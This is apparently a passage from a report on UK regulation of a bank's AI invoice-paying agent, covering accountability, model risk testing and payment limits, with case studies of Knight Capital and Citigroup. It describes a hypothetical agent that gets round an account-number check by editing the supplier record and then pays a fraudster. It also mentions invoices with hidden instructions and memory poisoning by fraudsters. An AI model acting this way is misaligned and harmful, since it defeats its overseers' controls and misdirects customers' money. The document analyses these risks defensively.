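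The company that supplies the language model has the strongest protection from blame. It may understand the model's weaknesses better than anyone at the bank, but none of its executives answers to the FCA for the bank's payments. Carl Ireland (2026) of the consultancy Jaywing complains in *The Mills Review: a smart long-term plan with a near-term problem* that the plan leaves traditional lenders carrying the risk. This fairly describes the present rules, though the bank chose to use the model and can stop using it. The complaint would be much stronger if every bank had to use one of three or four models to stay in business.

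### When nobody seems to be at fault

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a more radical argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias argued that neither of them can then fairly be held responsible, and nor can the machine. Society must therefore either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

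This argument, like the defence that nobody could have predicted what the model would do, is persuasive about a single misread invoice but weaker about the decision to use the agent. Someone who gives an unpredictable system access to a customer's bank account still controls how much money it can reach, how quickly it can pay and who monitors it, and the reasonable-steps test applies to those choices.

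The test also partly reflects Matthias's conditions. It does not penalise a manager for a failure that no competent person could have foreseen or prevented, so the SM&CR leaves some of the gap open by design.

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, helps to show which gaps the regime can close. Mills cites it in the analysis of the SM&CR. It separates four things that can go missing when people use AI:

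| What may be missing | At the invented bank | Does the SM&CR supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who deserves blame | Every manager acted sensibly, and the loss happened anyway | No, and it does not try to |
| Someone who can explain the action to those it affected | The bakery's owner asks why her money went to a stranger | Only indirectly, since senior managers answer to regulators and not to customers |
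| Someone who can account for it to the public | The FCA asks why the bank allowed payments up to £10,000 | Yes, if the bank kept good records |
| Someone who feels obliged to prevent harm beforehand | A manager worries about the agent before anything has gone wrong | Yes, and this may be the regime's greatest benefit |

Debates about punishment tend to overlook the last row. A named manager has a reason to ask awkward questions before launch whether or not the FCA brings a case, so the absence of AI enforcement cases does not prove that the regime has failed.

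Because the regulator bears the burden of proof, a manager might still conclude that it is safer not to know how an opaque agent works. The FCA can argue that a competent manager would have found out, but it may need an expert on language models to show this. Guidance on the minimum records to keep for an agent would help more than reviving the dropped presumption of responsibility, which would also catch managers who had done nothing wrong.

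### A dedicated AI function

According to Addleshaw Goddard, the FCA and PRA told MPs that a dedicated senior management function for AI was unnecessary. Kirk and colleagues note that Mills did not recommend any new functions. The argument against a dedicated AI function is that it would separate responsibility for AI from responsibility for the business that uses it.

Trading offers a more promising model. The SM&CR already requires firms to certify anyone who approves the use of a trading algorithm or monitors whether it complies with the rules. The PRA also expects banks to record in senior managers' statements of responsibilities who is responsible for algorithmic trading. The regulators could extend both requirements to agents that initiate payments. The invoice agent's product manager would then need to be certified, and the head of payments' statement would have to mention the agent.

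This would change little at a bank that has already named the right person. Its main benefit would be to make other banks do so. It would also add paperwork when the UK government wants to halve the regime's administrative burden, and it would not cover payment companies unless the government brought them into the regime.

### Safe harbours for careful managers

A safe harbour is a rule that protects someone from a penalty if they follow certain steps. For an invoice agent, the steps might be a limit of £500 per payment, a weekly test and a working off switch. A safe harbour would give careful managers the certainty they lack about penalties, and might persuade more of them to take responsibility for an agent.

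Firms might do only what the list required. An agent could still send out £2 million in a day by making 4,000 payments of £500 each, without breaking the limit on individual payments. The regulator could add a limit on the daily total, but fraudsters would look for the next omission, and the list would always be somewhat out of date.

A presumption in the manager's favour would be safer than complete immunity. The FCA would assume that a manager who had followed the steps had acted reasonably, but the manager would lose that protection if they had ignored a warning. A safe harbour should not cover the head of payments in the earlier example of the badly kept file, who postponed dealing with three suspicious payments that a clerk had reported. Since general guidance in the Handbook already gives firms and managers some protection, the FCA could probably achieve much of this by writing guidance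 instead of creating a new kind of immunity.

### Registering agents

Registration could apply to customers' agents or to a firm's own. For customers' agents, Mills recommends a trusted framework that would link each agent to a person and to a mandate, which records what the agent may do, its limits and how the customer can cancel the mandate. Mills prefers to develop the standards through Open Finance, the FCA's programme for letting customers share their financial data, but acknowledges that the programme may mature more slowly than AI spreads. Such a framework would help the bank decide whether to follow instructions from the bakery's assistant, but it would not show whether the head of payments had managed the bank's own agent properly.

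A register of firms' agents could also show the regulators how many banks depended on the same supplier, if it recorded which model each agent used. Mills describes how a widely used model might change its behaviour and show only slight signs of this at each firm. Suppose an update causes one extra wrong payment a day at each of 40 banks. Few banks would notice one more error among thousands of payments, but at the invented agent's average of £1,500 a payment, the banks together would be misdirecting about £60,000 a day.

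None of the senior managers at those banks could see the pattern, so all of them might have taken reasonable steps. Only someone with information from all the banks could see it, which is why Mills wants the FCA to build tools for monitoring many firms at once. The regulators would also need a way to make the supplier fix the problem. The Treasury Committee wanted the government to designate the main AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of 2026. In April, the Treasury said only that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions during the year.

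## Testing the agent as a model, including one a supplier built

Banks relied on models long before they had agents. They use them to estimate which borrowers will default, what a house is worth and how much a bad year might cost. A faulty model can do harm for months before anyone notices, so banks have procedures, known as model risk management, to list, test, approve and monitor their models. The head of payments would naturally look there for evidence that the invoice agent is safe. But banks developed these procedures for models that stay the same from one test to the next, and an agent may not.

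### What the PRA expects, and from which banks

The main UK text is the PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which banks usually call SS1/23. It took effect on 17 May 2024. As a supervisory statement, it sets out what the PRA expects and is not itself a rule, although Addleshaw Goddard describes it as having "enforcement bite". Its five principles ask a bank to:

- identify its models, keep a list of them and rank them by risk
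- govern them from the board down, with a senior manager accountable for the framework
- develop and use them soundly, and test them regularly
- have independent people validate them
- have remedies ready for a model that performs badly, such as restricting its use

The senior manager should be "the most senior individual with the responsibility for the risks" that models create, and the bank should record the role in that person's statement of responsibilities. This manager answers for whether the bank has suitable policies, independent testers and enough staff. Each model has an owner, who is accountable for its development, use and performance.

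At the invented bank, the chief risk officer could answer for the framework while the head of payments owned the agent. If the bank had no procedure for testing agents, the chief risk officer would have more to explain than the head of payments. The reverse would be true if the head of payments launched the agent without following an existing procedure.

SS1/23 applies only to UK banks, building societies and PRA-supervised investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. The PRA's *PS6/23* (2023), which set out the final policy, narrowed the scope to these firms. A bank with £8 billion of assets may well use the regulators' standard formulas instead, in which case SS1/23 does not apply to it.

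That is an odd boundary for agents, because a bank's permission to model mortgage losses has nothing to do with how many invoices its software pays. The PRA says other firms may find the principles useful, and the invented bank should follow them whether or not it has to. SS1/23 is the nearest thing to an accepted standard for what a competent head of payments would have tested, if the FCA ever asks.

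### Whether an agent is a model

SS1/23 defines a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques and assumptions to turn input data into output. Both the input and output can be qualitative. A language model easily fits this definition, since it uses statistical patterns to turn an invoice into an account number and an amount. Slides the Bank of England (2025) prepared for an October roundtable also describe SS1/23 as covering models that use AI.

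The complete agent is harder to classify as a model. Elsewhere in SS1/23, the PRA describes the output of models as "estimates, forecasts, predictions, or projections", and describes using a model as basing a business decision on that output. When a credit model puts a borrower's chance of default at 4%, a person or a separate rule still has to decide whether to lend. The invoice agent goes beyond an estimate and makes the payment itself, so a bank could argue that it is ordinary software with a model inside it.

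On that view, the bank would deal with each part separately:

| Part of the agent | Likely treatment under SS1/23 |
|---|---|
| The language model that reads invoices | A model |
| A score for how suspicious an invoice looks | A model, if the score is a statistical estimate |
| The rule that sends payments above £10,000 to a person | Not a model, but the bank should document and control it |
| The prompt, meaning the standing instructions the bank gives the language model | Unclear; most sensibly part of the language model's set-up |
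| Connections to the payments system and supplier records | Not models; ordinary software testing applies |

The parts of the agent that are not models would still need controls. The PRA asks banks to consider applying the relevant parts of SS1/23 to complex rules that materially affect decisions.

An agent can fail even when every part passes its own test. Suppose one check compares the account number on an invoice with the number the bank last paid for that supplier. The agent also has a tool for updating supplier records, because suppliers sometimes change banks. A forged invoice arrives with a new account number, and the check reports a mismatch. The agent updates the record to match the invoice, runs the check again and pays the fraudster. The language model read the invoice correctly, the check found the mismatch, and the tool updated the record as designed, so only a test of the complete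 agent would have found the fault.

The better reading is that the whole agent is a model. The definition includes a "system", and the PRA counts everyday operational decisions as business decisions. Picking the right account number from an untidy invoice is an estimate, even if a payment follows a second later. The bank should list the agent as one model and record its parts underneath. If a supervisor later took the narrower view, the bank would have done some unnecessary testing, which is a much smaller problem than missing the fault.

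### The American guidance leaves agents out

SR 11-7 was the best-known guidance on model risk for 15 years. The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in 2011. The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new text is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion of assets. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

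The new guidance, as quoted by American Banker, describes generative and agentic AI models as "novel and rapidly evolving" and so "not within the scope of this guidance". Generative models produce text, images or other content, so the exclusion would cover the invoice agent's language model as well as the agent itself.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that American banks' use of the excluded tools remains subject to general expectations on risk management and governance. KPMG (2026) notes that, even for models inside the scope, supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but will do so when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. In its bulletin on the change, the OCC (2026) said the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

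In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for reviewing what it now calls "Super Intelligence", a recent executive order's term for the technologies previously called AI. The OCC says the framework applies most to generative and agentic systems. Under it, a bank may classify the risk of each use by what would happen if it failed, how much agency the bank has transferred and how closely people oversee it. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

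This approach suits the invoice agent better than SS1/23's definition does, because it starts with the £6 million a day that the agent can move, so nobody has to settle whether a payment is an estimate. However, Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no enforceable standards and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. An American bank can use it to guess what an examiner will ask, but cannot assume that following it will be enough.

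### Listing and ranking the agent

Under SS1/23, the bank starts by entering the model in its model inventory. The entry covers the model's purpose, its limitations, the conditions in which it should work, what validators found and who is responsible. It should also compare the intended use with the actual use. For the invoice agent, the bank might record that the agent pays printed sterling invoices to UK accounts, and that the bank has not tested it on handwritten or foreign invoices.

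A name and version number usually identify the mortgage model a bank tested, but for the agent the bank also needs to record the version of the language model, the prompt, the tools the agent can use and what it can remember between invoices. Otherwise, the inventory entry may describe an earlier version of the agent. The PRA also expects the inventory to show how models depend on each other. If the complaints team uses the same language model, one faulty update could cause both wrong payments and poor replies to complaints about them.

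The bank then puts the agent in a risk tier, based on how material and complex it is. The tier determines how often and how rigorously the bank tests it. The agent is complex on almost every measure the PRA mentions, because it works from unstructured documents and its output is hard to explain and may be hard to reproduce.

Materiality is easier to get wrong. The PRA asks about the effect on a bank's solvency and financial performance, and about size, including the number of customers. A £90,000 loss hardly affects an £8 billion bank, but the agent would pay out £1.5 billion of customers' money over 250 working days. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists further factors from the American framework that would help here, including whether the bank can reverse a decision and which systems the agent has permission to use. The agent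 belongs in the top tier. If it started lower, the bank should reconsider the agent's tier whenever someone gives it a new tool.

### How many invoices are enough

Suppose the bank tests the agent on 2,000 old invoices before release, and it reads every one correctly. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^2,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.15%. The bank can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.15%, but it can't be as confident that the rate is below any smaller figure. At 4,000 payments a day, an error rate of 0.15% would mean six wrong payments a day, worth £9,000.

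As a rule of thumb, the number of invoices the agent must process without an error is three divided by the error rate the bank wants to rule out. To show with the same confidence that the agent makes fewer than one mistake in 10,000, the bank would need about 30,000 invoices without an error. A test this large is practical because the bank can compare the agent's answers with its records of what clerks paid in the past.

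The calculation works only if the test invoices resemble the ones the agent will receive. Fraudsters choose their invoices to exploit the agent's weaknesses, so a random sample shows almost nothing about how well it resists fraud. The bank also needs testers who try to deceive the agent, for example by hiding instructions in an invoice's small print. Even then, a good result shows only that the agent withstood the tricks the testers thought of.

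Language models can also give different answers to the same question. If the agent misreads a particular invoice one time in 20, a single test will miss the fault 95% of the time. The bank would have to run that invoice 59 times for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake. It cannot do this for every invoice, but it can for difficult ones, such as those that show two account numbers.

### Validating a model nobody can see inside

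Someone independent then has to validate the agent. The PRA says validators should take no part in developing a model and have no stake in whether the bank approves it. They check that the design is sound and that the bank has implemented it properly, and test whether the model continues to work.

The design review is the hardest part. A validator can ask why a credit model gives more weight to income than to savings, and judge the answer. A large language model has billions of internal numbers. The supplier may keep them secret, and the validator would learn little from them anyway.

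Firms raised this problem at three Bank of England roundtables in late 2025. In its February summary, the Bank of England (2026) reports that several participants thought the traditional approach to validation would not be sustainable "in its current form" as generative and agentic systems spread. They said tracing how a model's inputs led to its outputs was no longer workable for complex AI. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and setting limits on the whole system's results.

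This seems right for the invoice agent, but a validator who understands how a model works can judge how it will handle untested cases, which is hard to do with much confidence from results alone. If the bank relies only on results, it should compensate by reducing the amount of money the agent can lose.

The PRA has not adopted the roundtable participants' views as policy. Participants also praised SS1/23 as pragmatic, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. In its reply to the Treasury Committee, the Bank of England fairly cited the summary as evidence that the industry had welcomed its flexible approach. But the summary also contains a warning that the usual way of following SS1/23 may stop working. The April changes in the PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) did not address this, because they altered only one paragraph of SS1/23, about firms seeking permission to use their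 own capital models.

A validator can still test the agent without seeing inside the language model. The bank could give its validators invoices that the developers have never seen and a copy of the payments system that moves no money, so that they can test the complete agent, including its tools. The PRA also expects banks to compare a model with alternatives where possible, and here the alternative is the clerks. If they used to misdirect one payment in 2,000, the bank can compare the agent's error rate with that. It should compare the kinds of mistake too, since a clerk who sees the same odd invoice for the tenth time will probably ask somebody about it, and the agent may not.

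### Approving something that keeps changing

After validation, a person or committee approves the agent, perhaps on conditions. The approval should specify the exact set-up that the validators tested, because at least four things can change afterwards:

| What changes | An example | Why the old tests may no longer apply |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | A product manager tells the agent to pay early when a supplier offers a discount | It now has a reason to hurry past a query |
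| The tools | Engineers let it update supplier records | It can remove the discrepancy that a check relies on |
| The memory | It stores a note that one customer "always approves" a certain supplier | It may treat two identical invoices differently |
| The supplier's model | The supplier replaces it with a newer version | Every result came from a different model |

Bank staff decide on the first two changes, so the bank can require approval for them. The supplier decides on the last one. Memory is the most awkward because it changes through ordinary use, without anyone releasing a new version. A fraudster could send several small, genuine-looking invoices first, so that the agent's memory lists the sender as a trusted supplier. The validators should test the agent with both a full and an empty memory, and the bank should decide what the agent may store and for how long.

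The PRA expects banks to define which changes are material and what happens when someone makes one. If every edit to the prompt needed a committee's approval, the team would stop improving the agent or start making edits without reporting them. The bank could instead run a fixed set of test invoices automatically after each edit, and ask for a full validation when it changes the language model or adds a tool. It should also repeat the full validation periodically, since 20 edits that each seemed minor can together change the agent substantially.

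If developers keep adjusting the prompt until the agent passes a fixed set of tests, the agent may improve on those tests and at nothing else. The validators should therefore withhold some test invoices from the developers and replace them regularly.

### Monitoring when mistakes come to light late

Once the agent is live, the bank has to keep measuring how well it performs, and some errors take weeks to surface. A supplier who gives customers 30 days to pay may not complain about a missing payment for a month or more, so a first week without complaints is not very reassuring.

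The bank can find mistakes sooner by checking a sample. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong, which is four a day, and an employee checks 100 random payments each day. On average, the employee will find one mistake every ten working days, while the agent makes 40 in that time. It would be better to focus on payments to new account numbers, where fraud is more likely, and keep a smaller random sample to catch unexpected faults. Morrison Foerster reports that the American framework likewise suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm.

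The bank should decide in advance how many errors would lead it to restrict the agent or repeat the validation. Otherwise, after a bad week, a manager who likes the savings may find reasons to wait for another week's figures. These checks only measure the agent's performance, so the bank needs separate controls to stop a payment before it leaves the bank.

Checks like these matter more if supervisors lose confidence in having a person approve each action. Alexander (2026) reported in May in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, thought retaining overall accountability was more important. A senior manager who gives up individual approvals will need other evidence that the agent works.

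### What the bank should get from its supplier

Under SS1/23, a bank that buys a model should satisfy itself that the supplier has validated the model to the bank's own standards, and check that the supplier's data and assumptions are relevant. The bank should also validate its own use of the model and monitor the results.

The invented bank can do the last of these fairly well, but will struggle with the others. The supplier built its language model for thousands of purposes and may never have tested it on a British plumber's invoices. The supplier's general test scores are no substitute for that test. It may also refuse to disclose what data it used. The bank should record these shortcomings in the inventory, along with what it did to compensate.

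The PRA's separate statement on outsourcing, SS2/21, also applies. The bank does not need to spend long deciding whether using a language model counts as outsourcing, because the PRA expects equally robust controls over other supplier arrangements that carry similar risk. The PRA gives ready-made machine learning models as an example of a purchase that normally would not count, but a model that runs on the supplier's computers and reads the bank's invoices all day looks much more like a service.

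If the arrangement is material outsourcing, the bank should notify the PRA before entering into it. The written contract should give the bank, its auditors and its regulators rights of access, audit and information, and the bank needs a plan for ending the arrangement. If the supplier refuses terms that the bank needs to meet its regulatory obligations, the bank should tell the PRA.

For an agent, the contract needs some more specific terms:

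| Term | What the bank should ask for | A version that would not help much |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of changes | Four weeks' warning of any change that could affect the model's output | "We may improve the service from time to time" |
| Freezing a version | The right to stay on the tested version until the bank has tested its replacement | A freeze that the supplier can end without notice |
| Test access | The new version, running on the bank's own invoices, before the switch | The supplier's published test scores |
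| Logs | The model version, input and output for every payment, in a form the bank can copy and keep | Records that the supplier deletes after 30 days |
| Faults elsewhere | Prompt warning of serious faults that other customers find | A web page showing whether the service is online |

Four weeks is a reasonable period. By the earlier calculation, the bank needs about 30,000 invoices to show that a new version makes fewer than one mistake in 10,000. It can collect that many in seven and a half working days by running the new version beside the old one, without letting the new one pay anybody. The other two or three weeks give staff time to investigate mistakes and try to deceive the new version.

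A frozen version keeps its known weaknesses, including any that fraudsters have discovered, and the supplier will eventually want to retire it. The right to freeze gives the bank time to test but does not let it avoid change indefinitely.

A mid-sized bank may not get all of these terms. Participants in the Bank of England's roundtables said contract negotiations were slower because AI companies varied in how well they understood financial firms' obligations. Several suggested that the Bank could bring the two industries together to agree minimum standards. Such standards would help small banks most, because large banks have a better chance of negotiating their own terms.

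Some participants also expected changing supplier to become harder as firms built models into more of their core processes. The invented bank could test a second company's model every few months, even if the bank never deploys it. If the first supplier then refuses to give notice of changes, the bank can credibly threaten to leave.

### Why the bank answers for a model it cannot inspect

SS1/23 says boards and senior management remain "ultimately responsible" for model risk when their firm buys a model from an outside supplier. This can look unfair, since the supplier may be the only one who could have found a fault in the model.

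However, the bank chose the model and decides what it may do. The bakery's owner has a contract with the bank and probably does not know who the supplier is. If responsibility passed to the supplier, a bank could reduce its own by buying a model instead of building one, and would have less reason to ask how well the model worked.

Banks are also used to relying on things they cannot inspect. A manager cannot see inside a clerk's head, but can check the clerk's work and limit how much the clerk may pay. However, an update to a language model can cause a hundred agents to start making the same mistake on the same morning, which is unlikely to happen with a hundred clerks. This is why notice of changes matters so much.

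It is therefore worrying that 81% of firms in the survey relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about outside AI systems. An honest assurance may still not cover British invoices. TSB's chief information officer paid a personal fine after relying on a supplier's word about work that the supplier had not finished. A bank that cannot examine a model can still test it on the bank's own documents. If the supplier will not allow that, the bank should not let the model make payments.

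### Critical third parties

A single bank has little influence over a supplier that hundreds of financial firms use. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 therefore lets the Treasury designate a company as a critical third party if a failure or disruption in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The regulators' rules for these companies took effect on 1 January 2025. A designated company must manage the risks to its important services, test its resilience and report serious incidents to the regulators and affected firms.

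The Treasury makes each designation by regulations, so a bank can look up whether its supplier has been designated. The Treasury expected to make its first decisions in 2026, but does not appear to have designated a language model company by early December.

Designation would give the invented bank better information about serious incidents and might encourage its supplier to offer better terms. It would not bring the supplier's executives into the SM&CR or show that the model was suitable for paying invoices. The regime is mainly about keeping important services running. A language model could be available all year and still misread one account number in 100, and the bank would have to find such errors through its own tests.

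## Limiting, watching and stopping the agent

Testing can show that the invented bank's agent usually pays the right account, but some wrong payments will still get through. Their cost depends on how much money the agent can send before something stops it. Investment firms have faced this problem for decades, because their software buys and sells shares faster than anyone can follow. UK law already sets out in some detail how they must limit that software, watch it and switch it off.

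### The rules for trading algorithms

The main UK rules come from RTS 6, a technical standard under the EU's MiFID II markets directive that the UK kept after Brexit. They cover algorithmic trading, in which a computer decides such things as the timing, price or size of an order with little or no human involvement. The chapter on controls, the FCA's *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires a firm to:

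- test an algorithm away from live markets, and have someone designated by senior management authorise its release and any substantial update
- set limits beforehand on the price, value and number of its orders
- block unusually large orders automatically, and disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on
- monitor trading in real time, through both the trader in charge and an independent risk function
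- be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately, which the rules call "kill functionality"

Every year the firm must also assess its own compliance and test its systems at twice the highest volumes of the previous six months. The risk function writes the report, internal audit checks it and senior management approves it. The opening articles of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the original text of RTS 6, keep a firm fully responsible for trading software it buys. The firm's compliance staff must have access to the kill function or always be able to reach someone who does.

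The chapter's latest amendment, in October 2025, replaced references to EU law in the annual assessment with references to UK rules and left the duties much as they were. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), published in August, found that all ten firms reviewed had adequate controls on orders before they went out. Many ran these controls on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. But some firms had not recorded who was responsible for the controls, and some that used other companies' algorithms did not understand well how the supplier had developed them. The FCA required attestations from two of the firms to make sure they improved, according to its freedom of information reply, *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

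### Who approves an algorithm

The certification requirement for people who approve trading algorithms also covers approving changes to them, and it applies to algorithms the firm has bought. If a junior and a senior employee approve the same point, the FCA normally treats only the senior one as the approver. If the firm's procedures don't require the senior employee to review the decision in detail, the FCA treats both as approvers.

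In its *Algorithm approval process*, the PRA expects the firms it supervises to ensure that each algorithm has owners who are accountable for its use and performance. The PRA's *Testing and deployment* adds that a competent team that did not help write the code should test it.

These rules don't cover the invoice agent, because they define a trading algorithm by its use in trading. An agent that chose and placed share orders by itself would fall under them, whether or not it contained a language model. A firm whose agent buys £1,500 of shares must therefore have a designated authoriser and a kill function, while a bank whose agent sends £1,500 of a customer's money to a stranger has only the general duty to maintain suitable controls. The FCA lists the head of a unit that processes payments as an example of a manager who may need a certificate, depending on the unit's importance, but this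 would not cover a product manager who approves a new version of the agent.

In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5 for brokers with direct access to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that the rule required controls to block duplicate orders and orders above preset financial limits. The broker's chief executive also had to sign a certificate every year stating that the controls complied. RTS 6 has no equivalent, and the UK relies on the SM&CR to identify a responsible person.

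### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker, accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. In late July 2012 it began installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. A technician missed one server, and no procedure required a second person to check the work.

The missed server still held code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades without testing what remained. If anything activated Power Peg again, it would keep ordering shares after filling a customer's order.

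On 1 August the new software activated Power Peg. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. In the first 45 minutes of trading, the faulty code turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Engineers tried to repair the system while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

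Knight lost more than $460 million and paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule. Knight had no check comparing the orders that left the router with those that had entered it, no firm-wide limit that stopped trading automatically, and no instructions for staff on when to disconnect a faulty system.

The chief executive had signed the annual certificate in March. It said Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have said that the controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error but still treated it as a breach by the firm. Knight's reviews had never considered whether it needed controls in case the router malfunctioned. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements to support the certificate, but the SEC brought its case only against the firm.

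### Citigroup, May 2022

Citigroup's error began with a person, although an algorithm carried it out. On a bank holiday morning, a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of shares to offset a risk. The FCA reconstructed what happened almost to the second:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The team that monitors such orders hands over to another desk because of staff leave |
| 08:54 | The trader types 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars, creating a $444 billion order |
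| 08:56 | A pop-up lists 711 warnings, of which 18 are visible without scrolling. The trader overrides all those that can be overridden, and an algorithm starts selling |
| 09:07 | The trader notices an unexpected position |
| 09:10 | The trader cancels what is left of the order |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team emails the covering desk. It gets no reply and follows up four hours later |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares and lost $48 million, and a European share index briefly fell by just over 4%. The law firm Linklaters calculates in *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design* that automatic systems blocked 95% of the order and that manual controls missed the rest.

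The missing control was an absolute limit on the total value of a basket of shares, which Citigroup's New York desk had had since 2013. A failed data feed made things worse, because the one total the trader checked showed minus 58 million, as the trader expected. Another warning showed that the order's value could not be calculated. The invoice agent needs a stricter rule, under which a payment should wait if the agent cannot load the supplier's previous account number.

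The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls. Traders had changed one limit on order values 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval. The firm had also tested its systems one at a time and never followed a trade through all of them.

The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, in the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised it. The Swiss exchange's regulator later added a fine of 500,000 Swiss francs, about $568,000. Insurance Journal's *Citi Fined by Swiss Exchange Regulator Over 2022 Fat-Finger Flash Crash* (2025) quotes Citigroup calling the incident "an individual error that was identified and corrected within minutes".

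Neither UK notice penalises an individual. Fortune (2024) reported that nobody had publicly identified the trader. The trader has since left Citigroup, according to Caproasia's *Citigroup Fat Finger Trader Received 711 Warnings but Approved the Orders* (2024). The regulators do not appear to have published any action against a senior manager either, although the SM&CR had applied to the firm for six years.

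Naming a senior manager therefore does not guarantee a personal penalty. The regulators may have investigated Citigroup's managers and found that they had acted reasonably. It may also be hard to blame one manager for a limit that had been missing for nine years. By contrast, TSB's chief information officer had given his board a specific assurance that the PRA could examine. If a single document showed that the invented bank's head of payments had considered a limit and rejected it, that person would be easier to pursue than Citigroup's managers.

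### Approving everything, or checking some of it

Having a person approve every payment is the most obvious safeguard, but one person approving all 4,000 in an eight-hour day would have 7.2 seconds for each, barely enough time to open the invoice. Confirmation steps can also fail, as when Citigroup's trader clicked through a warning box and then a confirmation box showing a total of about $196 billion.

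The bank could check a random sample after payment instead. If 0.5% of payments are wrong, which is 20 a day, the chance that a sample of *n* payments contains at least one wrong payment is about 1 − 0.995^*n*. The table is based on two minutes per check and also covers a better agent that gets one payment in 1,000 wrong.

| Random checks a day | Chance of finding a mistake if 0.5% are wrong | Chance if 0.1% are wrong | Staff time |
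|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 10% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 300 | 78% | 26% | 10 hours |
| 600 | 95% | 45% | 20 hours |

If the fault persists, the chance that a daily sample of 100 payments finds at least one mistake at the 0.5% error rate rises to about 92% over five days. By then, the agent will have made about 100 wrong payments, worth about £150,000 at the average size.

### Limits, and the minutes before anyone notices

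At its normal pace, the agent makes 500 payments an hour. If a fault went unnoticed for 45 minutes, as long as Knight's trading lasted, it could affect 375 payments. They would come to £562,500 at the average size, or £3.75 million if every one were at the £10,000 limit. The worst case is simply the number of payments multiplied by the limit:

| Time before the agent stops | Payments | Worst case at £10,000 | At £2,000 | At £500 |
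|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 4,000 | £40 million | £8 million | £2 million |
| 45 minutes | 375 | £3.75 million | £750,000 | £187,500 |
| 15 minutes | 125 | £1.25 million | £250,000 | £62,500 |
| 6 minutes | 50 | £500,000 | £100,000 | £25,000 |

Lower limits take more staff time. If 800 of the day's payments exceeded £2,000, approving them at two minutes each would take nearly 27 hours, so the bank would need four people. Stopping the agent after 15 minutes instead of 45 cuts the worst case by two-thirds and may need no extra approvers, if software can detect the fault.

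But the table assumes that the agent pays at its normal rate. If a fault made it pay once a second, it would send 2,700 payments in 45 minutes, worth up to £27 million. The bank therefore needs a limit on the total as well as on each payment. The agent normally sends £750,000 an hour, so the payments system could refuse anything beyond £1 million in any hour. That would cap the total over 45 minutes at £1 million, however fast the agent paid.

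This limit would not stop the forged invoices in the earlier example, because 60 payments averaging £1,500 look like ordinary business. A limit on payments to accounts the bank has never paid before would work better. Suppose the bank makes about 200 of these a day, or roughly six every 15 minutes. If the agent had to stop after 20 in any 15 minutes, a sudden burst of forgeries would get the fraudster about £30,000 at most, instead of £90,000. The fraudster could still spread the invoices over several days, so the bank would also need the checks on individual payments.

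The payments system should also block any payment that would bring the total paid on an invoice above the invoice amount. This is the nearest equivalent to the comparison Knight lacked, and it would stop the agent from paying the same bill repeatedly.

All these limits belong in the payments system, where the agent can't change them. The people who use the agent shouldn't be able to change them easily either, as Citigroup's 985 unapproved changes suggest. RTS 6 lets a trading firm release a blocked order only in exceptional cases and for a specific trade, after the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorised it. The bank could adopt that rule almost verbatim.

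Temporary changes to limits need an end date. In March 2020, because the pandemic had made markets volatile, Citigroup loosened a control that suspended orders when a share price moved too far, raising the threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new figure until after the error two years later. If the head of payments raises a limit for the Christmas rush, the limit should return to its old level automatically in January.

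### Alerts that somebody has to answer

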